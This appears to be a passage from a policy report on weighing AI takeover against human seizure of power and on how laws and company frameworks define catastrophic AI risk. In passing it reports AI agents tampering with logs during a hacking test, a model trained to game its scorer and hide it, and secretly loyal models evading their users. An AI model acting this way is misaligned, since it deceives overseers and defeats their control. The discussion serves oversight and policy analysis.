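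Forethought also suggests ways to spread power without releasing everything. The leading developer could be required to sell cheap access to models nearly as good as its best, or to sell competitors the weights of models trained with a tenth as much effective computation (computation adjusted for better algorithms). Rivals could then stay close behind while the most capable model stayed secured.

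### A worked example

Suppose the government in the opening example asks whether its merger is worthwhile. Its advisers estimate that the merger would cut the chance of an AI takeover from 10% to 6% and raise the chance of permanent human rule from 3% to 8%. Assume that these outcomes can't both happen and that an AI takeover would destroy the whole value of the future, which the advisers set at 100.

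| | Without the merger | With the merger |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of AI takeover | 10% | 6% |
| Chance of permanent human rule | 3% | 8% |
| Total chance of either | 13% | 14% |
| Expected loss if human rule is equally bad | 13 | 14 |
| Expected loss if human rule is 80% as bad | 12.4 | 12.4 |
| Expected loss if human rule is half as bad | 11.5 | 10 |

The merger lowers the risk from misaligned AI by four percentage points and raises the risk of human rule by five. This makes things worse overall if the two outcomes are equally bad, but better if human rule would destroy only half as much value. The merger breaks even if human rule would destroy 80% as much value, because four is 80% of five. The starting levels of the two risks don't affect this result.

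Two officials could therefore agree on every probability and still disagree about the merger. Davidson leans towards thinking human rule would be worse than AI rule, so on these figures he should oppose it. Herd is far more hopeful about a secure human ruler and should support it.

Real estimates would be much less certain than these invented ones. If the merger cut the chance of an AI takeover by only two points, human rule would have to be less than 40% as bad as an AI takeover for the merger to be worthwhile. The government can also improve the policy by adding checks on the project's leaders. If these limited the increase in the risk of human rule to three points, the merger would be worthwhile even if human rule were somewhat worse than an AI takeover.

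### Measures that could reduce both risks

Outside auditors could look for deceptive behavior in a model and also for signs that a company's leaders were misusing it. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, proposes that AI companies give independent evaluators the same kind of access as employees. AP's *The problem with slowing down AI* reports that the evaluators would have offices, access badges and company laptops. Three outside researchers spent six days at OpenAI after the July break-in, and their visit is evidence that such access can reveal a great deal, though they arrived after the damage was done. Amodei lists the evaluators' duties as verifying safety practices, reporting incidents and assessing alignment. An evaluator who did only this might miss an executive using an obedient model to plan a coup.

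Evaluators also need to be independent. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, argues that supervisors in banks have influence only because the government requires them to be there. He expects poorly paid evaluators to seek jobs at the companies they examine, and well-paid ones to depend on funders with a stake in those companies. He compares the arrangement to Arthur Andersen's auditing of Enron before the energy company collapsed in 2001. *The American Conservative* says that Anthropic has hired the consulting firm Accenture as an evaluator for $1 billion over five years, which would give Accenture a financial reason not to offend Anthropic.

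Whistleblower protection helps when an employee has seen something that an auditor has not. AI workers seem willing to speak publicly, since 1,386 employees of leading companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement calling for tools to control the speed of AI development. But signing a general statement with a thousand colleagues takes much less courage than exposing an employer's secret alone. Whistleblowing also requires a human witness, and the more work companies give to AI, the fewer witnesses there will be. A confidential channel to a regulator or legislature would let employees report abuses without publishing information that could help thieves.

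Published rules for a model's behavior let outsiders compare what the model does with what its developer promised. They can cover both risks. Anthropic's rules, for example, forbid helping with either kind of takeover. However, those rules don't cover the version of Claude supplied to the US Department of Defense, where a loyal AI workforce would be especially dangerous. Also, only training can make a model follow rules, and the July break-in showed that training doesn't yet do so reliably.

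Tests for hidden loyalties would help against both a usurper and a misaligned AI, because in both cases the model would be concealing its aims. In 2025, Samuel Marks and colleagues at Anthropic trained a model to exploit flaws in the system that scored its answers and to hide that it was doing so, then asked four teams to find out what was wrong with it. Three teams succeeded. The fourth, the only one without access to the weights and training data, failed. This is encouraging, and it suggests that auditors need more than the ability to chat with a model. But the teams knew they were looking for a problem, and a real conspirator would probably hide a loyalty more carefully and might destroy the training records.

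Shared control would require several parties to agree on important decisions. Forethought's *The International AGI Project Series* (2026) examines a joint project between governments. The stakes could be very high, because the first project to build AGI might become a world government in practice if AI then improved fast enough, a possibility that Forethought's *AGI and World Government* considers. Forethought discusses Intelsat, the international satellite organization founded in 1964, as one model. Its members' votes depended on how much they invested, which initially gave the United States a majority. The same rule in an AGI project might persuade the United States to join, but a US majority would give other countries little protection from Washington.

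Votes also have little effect if one member can ignore them. If all the project's computers were in Nevada, an American president could send troops to take them. The members could spread the computers across several countries, but then each site would need protection from thieves. A country with a veto could also block an emergency shutdown. A better rule might let any member stop a model but require several to approve a more powerful one.

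### The 2026 proposals to slow AI development

In September 2026 Amodei proposed slowing AI development through embedded evaluators, coordination among companies in democratic countries, and cooperation with authoritarian governments where possible. He argued that AI had begun to speed up its own development, and that a more capable version of the agent swarm that attacked Hugging Face could cause catastrophic damage. Amodei (2026) then outlined possible legislation in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. Digi24's *Fondatorul Anthropic vrea o lege care să limiteze capacitatea modelelor avansate* reports that the legislation would bar an advanced model from autonomously improving its own abilities for 60 to 90 days. Such legislation may become more likely when Democrats take control of Congress in January, according to *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*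 (Stanton, 2026).

Many critics objected that a slowdown would concentrate power, by which they mostly meant market power. In NPR's *How an 'AI freeze' could make big AI companies bigger* (2026), David Bellamy, a researcher at an institute that develops open-source AI, says that whoever had the strongest model when a freeze began would dominate. He estimates that his institute's model is about six months behind the leaders. Nick Frosst, a co-founder of the AI company Cohere, makes a similar argument about companies that already have the most money and computers. Four consumers have sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, alleging that the companies illegally agreed to slow down.

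Part of this criticism is aimed at a stronger measure than Amodei proposed, because he explicitly rejected a halt to training. A speed limit that applied only to the most advanced models might help smaller companies catch up. The critics have a better case if the rules are expensive to follow or if the leading companies help write them, although market dominance alone would still not amount to entrenched power.

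Brivael Le Pogam, a co-founder of the AI video company Argil, raised an objection closer to the danger of permanent rule. According to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), he complained that Amodei discusses at length how to align AI but not how to align the officials who would be able to shut it down. Chinese state media objected to the concentration of power between countries. Alberto, in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, quotes the *Global Times* as calling the proposal an attempt to preserve Washington's "monopolistic hegemony" in advanced AI.

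Supporters also make arguments about the distribution of power. Amodei opposes stopping AI development altogether, partly because authoritarian states might then build advanced AI first. According to Axios' *First look* (2026), the AI Futures Project expects its slower timetable to ease several problems, including both loss of control and concentrated power. In 80,000 Hours' *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*, Kokotajlo combines the slowdown with radical transparency and wide access to AI, which are meant to stop the two governments from keeping its benefits and secrets to themselves.

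The combination works only while the agreement lasts. Forethought's *Plan A's problem with dry tinder* points out that the deal would pause software progress from about 2030 but allow computing power to grow roughly 100-fold by 2033 and another 100-fold by 2040. If the deal collapsed in 2040, AI could start improving itself with roughly 10,000 times as much computing power as in 2030. Developers would have less time to notice that a system was misaligned, and a government that had secretly prepared for the collapse might gain a lead that nobody could close.

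## What AI laws, company policies and international reports count as catastrophic

Any rule that makes AI companies slow down or report accidents has to specify which dangers it covers. Two American states, the European Union and the leading AI companies have each listed such dangers. Most of the lists include AI systems that escape human control, but few mention people who use AI to seize power. Under the state laws, a risk counts as catastrophic at about 50 casualties, whereas scholars usually set the threshold in the millions.

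### Fifty people or a billion dollars

California's Senate Bill 53, enacted in September 2025, requires the largest AI developers to publish how they assess and manage "catastrophic risk". AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) reproduces the text. A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that a developer's model will contribute to "the death of, or serious injury to, more than 50 people", or to more than $1 billion in property damage or loss. The harm must come from a single incident in which the model does one of the following:

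- It gives expert-level help in creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear (CBRN) weapon.
- Without meaningful human oversight, it carries out a cyberattack, or does something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it.
- It evades the control of its developer or user.

New York's governor signed the RAISE Act in December 2025 and an amended version in March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. The law takes effect in January 2027. Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) says the amendment replaced New York's own definition with California's definition of catastrophic risk. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* also says the two states' definitions are now identical.

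Bostrom and Cirkovic treat 10 million deaths or $10 trillion in losses as a clear case of a global catastrophe. The states' casualty threshold is 50, which a single airliner crash could meet. That is 200,000 times lower, and the real gap is wider because the states also count serious injuries. Their financial threshold, $1 billion, is 10,000 times lower.

The figure of 50 is as arbitrary as the scholars' numbers. An earlier draft of SB 53, which a California Assembly committee analysed, set the casualty threshold at more than 100 people killed or seriously injured. Lawmakers later halved that number but kept the billion-dollar threshold.

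A low threshold makes sense for laws that work mainly through disclosure. If companies had to plan only for disasters that killed 10 million people, officials might learn nothing until it was too late. SB 53 also requires developers to report "critical safety incidents" within 15 days, or within 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury. Loss of control over a model is reportable if it injures even one person. A model that deceives its developer to get around monitoring can be reportable even if nobody is hurt, as long as the deception shows a materially higher catastrophic risk and the developer wasn't deliberately testing for it. The July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face arguably qualifies, since the agents tried to tamper with logs during a test of their hacking skills. IRMI's *The New York Responsible Artificial Intelligence Safety and Education (RAISE)* lists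 the same kinds of incident as SB 53.

The single-incident requirement excludes harm that builds up. If a chatbot contributed to one death in each of 60 towns, no single case would come near the threshold. Gradual disempowerment would fall outside the definition for the same reason, however far it went.

From 2027, SB 53 requires California's Department of Technology to recommend each year whether to update the definitions of "frontier model", "frontier developer" and "large frontier developer". This requirement does not cover the definition of "catastrophic risk", so the hazards the law counts as catastrophic could stay the same while the technology changes.

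### Companies with two definitions

In version 3.4 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), a voluntary plan for managing the worst risks, Anthropic uses "catastrophic risk" to mean the most severe potential harms, "such as existential threats or fundamental destabilization of global systems", and declines to use California's definition. One of the policy's thresholds concerns AI that could replace the rare experts needed to develop new biological or chemical weapons capable of at least as much damage as COVID-19.

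Anthropic deals with SB 53 in a separate compliance framework, which covers cyberattacks, CBRN weapons, sabotage by AI and loss of control. Anthropic therefore uses "catastrophic" for a disaster with as few as 51 victims in this framework, and for one on the scale of COVID-19 in another document.

The April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* defines severe harm as "the death or grave injury of thousands of people" or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. If "thousands" means at least 2,000, this is about 40 times the states' threshold but only 1/5,000 of 10 million. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, written to comply with the California law and the EU code, gives figures of 50 people and $1 billion. But it counts "fatalities", while the law also counts serious injuries. An accident that seriously injured 60 people and killed nobody would meet the law's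 threshold but not the number in OpenAI's summary of it.

A company could therefore truthfully report that a model posed a catastrophic risk under state law but not under its own policy. Anyone comparing such reports needs to check which definition the company used.

The European Union's AI Act regulates "systemic risk" without setting a numerical threshold for harm. Systemic risk comes from the most advanced models, significantly affects the EU market and can spread widely, with effects on health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. The *Code of Practice for GPAI* (2025) helps developers of general-purpose AI comply with the Act. Companies that sign the code must report a single death within 10 days of learning that their model was involved, and serious harm to someone's health within 15 days.

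Under the code, companies should also consider how hard a harm would be to reverse and whether a few actors could trigger it. These factors are much better than a count of victims for assessing a bloodless takeover. However, they only help companies identify risks, and don't require any company to examine takeovers.

### The lists side by side

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* is a scientific review by more than 100 experts, led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio. Governments commissioned it to inform policy, so it has no legal force. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* is one of the twelve company policies in METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*. The table uses version 3.0 of that framework, from September 2025.

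| Document | Harm threshold | Hazards listed | Loss of control covered? | Concentration of power covered? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53, California | More than 50 people dead or seriously injured, or over $1 billion in property damage, in one incident | CBRN weapons, cyberattacks and other crimes without human oversight, evading control | Yes | No |
| RAISE Act, New York, as amended | Same as California | Same as California | Yes | No |
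| EU code of practice | No number | CBRN weapons, loss of control, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation, plus others that companies identify | Yes | Only as an example of other risks to consider |
| *International AI Safety Report 2026* | No number | Criminal use, manipulation, cyberattacks, biological and chemical weapons, unreliable systems, loss of control, effects on jobs and human autonomy | Yes | No section of its own |
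| Anthropic, scaling policy | No general number | Biological and chemical weapons, misaligned AI, automated research | Yes, as misaligned AI | Partly, through the balance of power and limits on insiders |
| OpenAI, Preparedness Framework | Thousands dead or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars | Biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, AI that improves itself | Partly | No |
| OpenAI, governance framework | More than 50 deaths or $1 billion in one incident | CBRN weapons, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation, loss of control | Yes | No |
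| Google DeepMind, version 3.0 | No number | CBRN weapons, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation, automated AI research, misalignment | Yes, though the approach is exploratory | No |

Official lists therefore generally include misaligned AI and mostly omit entrenched power. All eight documents cover loss of control at least in part. None requires developers to always assess concentration of power as a hazard, though two give it less weight. Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025), of the AI safety organization Apollo Research, point out that a bill by the US senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal also addresses loss of control.

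Loss of control can appear on a list of catastrophic risks even if no one can measure it well. OpenAI's governance framework sorts models into three tiers, from models that deceive only when heavily prompted to models that evade human control in ways no monitoring can reliably detect. OpenAI describes these tiers as exploratory, except for the part on self-improving AI.

The EU code defines loss of control as humans losing the ability to "reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model". That definition would cover an AI that refused to help its developer with a coup and resisted retraining, but not one that obeyed and helped.

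### Where concentrated power does appear

The EU code lists concentration of power among the examples companies should draw on when they look for further risks. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, explains that companies must always assess the four specified risks and are also expected to identify others. So a company has to consider concentration of power, but can decide that its model poses no such risk. At least one document in METR's collection, a *Safety Security Framework* (2025), repeats the code's wording and includes concentration of power among the risks for review.

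Anthropic's scaling policy comes closer to addressing the danger of a coup from inside an AI company. One of its thresholds concerns AI that could replace large teams of top researchers, partly because such AI might rapidly disrupt the global balance of power. Above that threshold, Anthropic recommends that every developer be able to show that even malicious insiders couldn't use its AI to cause a catastrophe. This would probably mean restricting and monitoring everyone "up to and including the company's CEO".

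It is unusual for a company to publish this about its own chief executive, but the recommendation is for the whole industry, and Anthropic doesn't promise to follow it alone. The company does plan to log all critical AI development and search the logs for worrying behavior by people and AI. Under the same policy, however, the chief executive and one other officer normally make the final decision on whether the company's risk assessments are adequate. The board and an outside trust receive the assessments, but Anthropic needs their approval only if it justifies going ahead largely by comparing its risks with those from other developers.

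The clearest exception is the constitution that Anthropic published for Claude in January 2026, which absolutely bans Claude from helping anyone seize extreme power illegitimately. In less flagrant cases, Claude should consider whether the method is fair or relies on fraud or coercion, whether courts, elections and a free press can still check the resulting power, and whether the people involved are acting openly. The constitution is more specific about political power than either state law, but it is a set of instructions for a model, so it doesn't require anyone to measure or report the risk.

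Anthropic has not asked governments to impose a similar duty on developers. Its *Policy on the AI Exponential* (June 2026) proposes that developers of the most capable models should have to test for four categories of catastrophic risk: biological weapons, cyberattacks, loss of control, and automated research, which could make the other three worse. OpenAI has a similar gap between its principles and its procedures. Its 2018 charter promised to avoid uses of AI that "unduly concentrate power", but neither of its frameworks has a category for such uses.

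SB 53 might unintentionally cover some attempts to seize power. Suppose an AI company sells the army a model that is secretly loyal to the company's chief executive. The model would evade the control of its user, so it would count as a catastrophic risk if it were likely to cause enough deaths or damage.

The law is harder to apply to an openly loyal robot army. If a president's officers chose 500 protesters as targets and the robots shot them, the robots would be using ordinary weapons under human oversight and not evading anyone's control, so none of the three kinds of conduct would clearly apply. If the president gave only a general order and let the robots choose their own targets, the killings might count as murder committed without meaningful human oversight. The law is therefore more likely to cover a massacre if the president controls it less closely. A coup that killed nobody and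 damaged no property wouldn't meet the threshold.

### Why the lists differ from the full range of risks

The simplest reason to list misaligned AI is that existing law barely covered it. Criminal law punishes people, and if an AI system steals or kills on its own, there may be no person who intended the crime. SB 53 fills this gap by covering acts that would be crimes "if the conduct had been committed by a human". By contrast, staging a coup is already a crime, constitutions limit what presidents may do, and competition law limits what companies may do.

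This is a good reason not to write a second law against coups, but a less convincing reason to leave coups out of risk assessments, because the existing safeguards depend on soldiers and officials who can refuse to obey. A legislature could keep its treason laws unchanged and still ask developers to show that nobody has planted a hidden loyalty in a military model.

OpenAI has explicitly given measurability as a reason for its choice of risks. The Decoder's *OpenAI updates risk framework to assess advanced AI capabilities* describes five criteria that a danger must meet before OpenAI tracks it: plausible, measurable, severe, novel, and either immediate or irreversible. A permanent seizure of power could meet most of these. But OpenAI's tests measure what a model can do, while the danger of a coup depends on who controls the model and who can stop them. Two identical models would get the same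 scores even if a parliament controlled one and a general controlled the other.

Still, parts of this risk are easier to measure than an AI's hidden aims. An auditor could count the people who can use a company's best model without safeguards, or check whether one executive acting alone can change its training. OpenAI also lists loss of control while admitting that its measurements of that risk are at an early stage, so the difficulty of measuring can't be the whole explanation.

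Political sensitivity probably matters too, because asking whether a president or chief executive might abuse an AI sounds like an accusation, while asking whether the AI might escape does not. Asking about abuse would be particularly hard for a regulator who reported to that president. SB 53 excludes the "lawful activity of the federal government" from its definition of catastrophic risk. American states have limited power to regulate the federal government, which is an ordinary legal reason for the exclusion. It would not cover a coup, which would be unlawful, but the purchases that made the coup possible might be legal. The EU's AI Act also exempts AI used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, the areas where a usurper would most want loyal systems.

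The people who write the lists may also have an interest in what they contain. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* notes that company safety policies served as a foundation for SB 53, the RAISE Act and the EU's AI Act. Companies have good reason to fear losing control of their products, but less reason to describe their own leaders as a hazard. Laws that borrow from company policies can leave out the risk from leaders too, even if nobody intended it. This doesn't prove that a company or government left the risk out to protect itself, and Anthropic's proposed limits on chief executives are evidence against that explanation.

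The treatment of manipulation shows how much a list can depend on who sets the criteria. Goldman and Kahn (2025) reported in *OpenAI updated its safety framework* that in April 2025 OpenAI stopped testing models before release for their ability to persuade or manipulate people, which might help someone swing an election. The EU code then made harmful manipulation one of its four specified risks, so OpenAI's governance framework now includes it. The law has not restored the old tests, however, and OpenAI still thinks monitoring after release is often a better remedy than testing beforehand.

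### Whether extreme risks crowd out present harms

Some critics think these lists pay too much attention to extreme risks. Regulators have limited staff and companies have limited safety budgets, so work on an AI that might one day escape takes resources away from preventing discrimination, fraud and chatbots that harm vulnerable users. If the most dramatic dangers always come first, people who are being harmed now may wait indefinitely for help.

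Hugging Face's *EU AI Act* warned that the effort devoted to the categories chosen in the first draft of the EU code would probably leave risks with better recent evidence short of resources. It also doubted that tests of a model in isolation could deal with harms that depend on how people use it. *Letter to Virkkunen about AI code* (2025), addressed to the European commissioner responsible for technology, argued that the AI Act requires companies to assess any systemic risk their models pose, including risks to fundamental rights and society.

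The final code partly addresses these criticisms. Companies have to consider privacy, discrimination and mental health when they look for further risks, but only the four specified risks always require a full assessment. Hugging Face's point about evidence is also weaker now, at least for cyberattacks and loss of control, because OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026.

Rules for extreme risks can also help with present harms. A company that sets up a system for reporting a dangerous model can use it to report an ordinary injury, and the EU code requires both kinds of report. SB 53 also did not stop California from acting on a more immediate problem. Two weeks after it became law, the governor signed a bill requiring companies that offer companion chatbots to have a procedure for users who express suicidal thoughts. This is only one example, and nobody can know what else the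 legislature might have done with the time it spent on SB 53.

Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi, political scientists at the University of Zurich, tested part of the objection in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (2025). They ran three online survey experiments with 10,800 people in total in the United States and Britain, and published their plans in advance so that they couldn't choose a convenient analysis afterwards. They randomly assigned participants to read news headlines that presented AI as a catastrophic threat, described its immediate effects on society, or emphasized its benefits. Participants then rated how much various dangers from AI concerned them.

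People who read headlines about catastrophe became more worried about catastrophic risks, but no less worried about immediate harms. Participants were generally much more concerned about immediate harms than about existential ones. They were randomly assigned what to read, so the difference in worry is good evidence of the headlines' effect. The result counts against the idea that frightening stories about the distant future make the public forget about discrimination or misinformation.

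Hoes and Gilardi's experiments are much weaker evidence about lawmakers and funders, because they measured worry, which has no fixed total. A participant can give every danger the highest rating, but a committee with time for ten hearings can't hold ten on loss of control and ten on discrimination. Similarly, a foundation that moves a million dollars from one subject to the other has less to spend on the first, even if its directors care about both as much as before. The experiments also measured people's answers soon after they had read a few headlines, not the effect of years of news coverage. Hoes and Gilardi chose the headlines, so their results can't show whether newspapers print fewer stories about present harms when they print more about extinction.

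To test the objection directly, researchers would have to track hearings, grants and regulators' working hours over several years. A fall in spending on present harms wouldn't by itself show crowding out. Researchers would also need to know whether the money had gone to extreme risks, and whether it would otherwise have gone to present harms.
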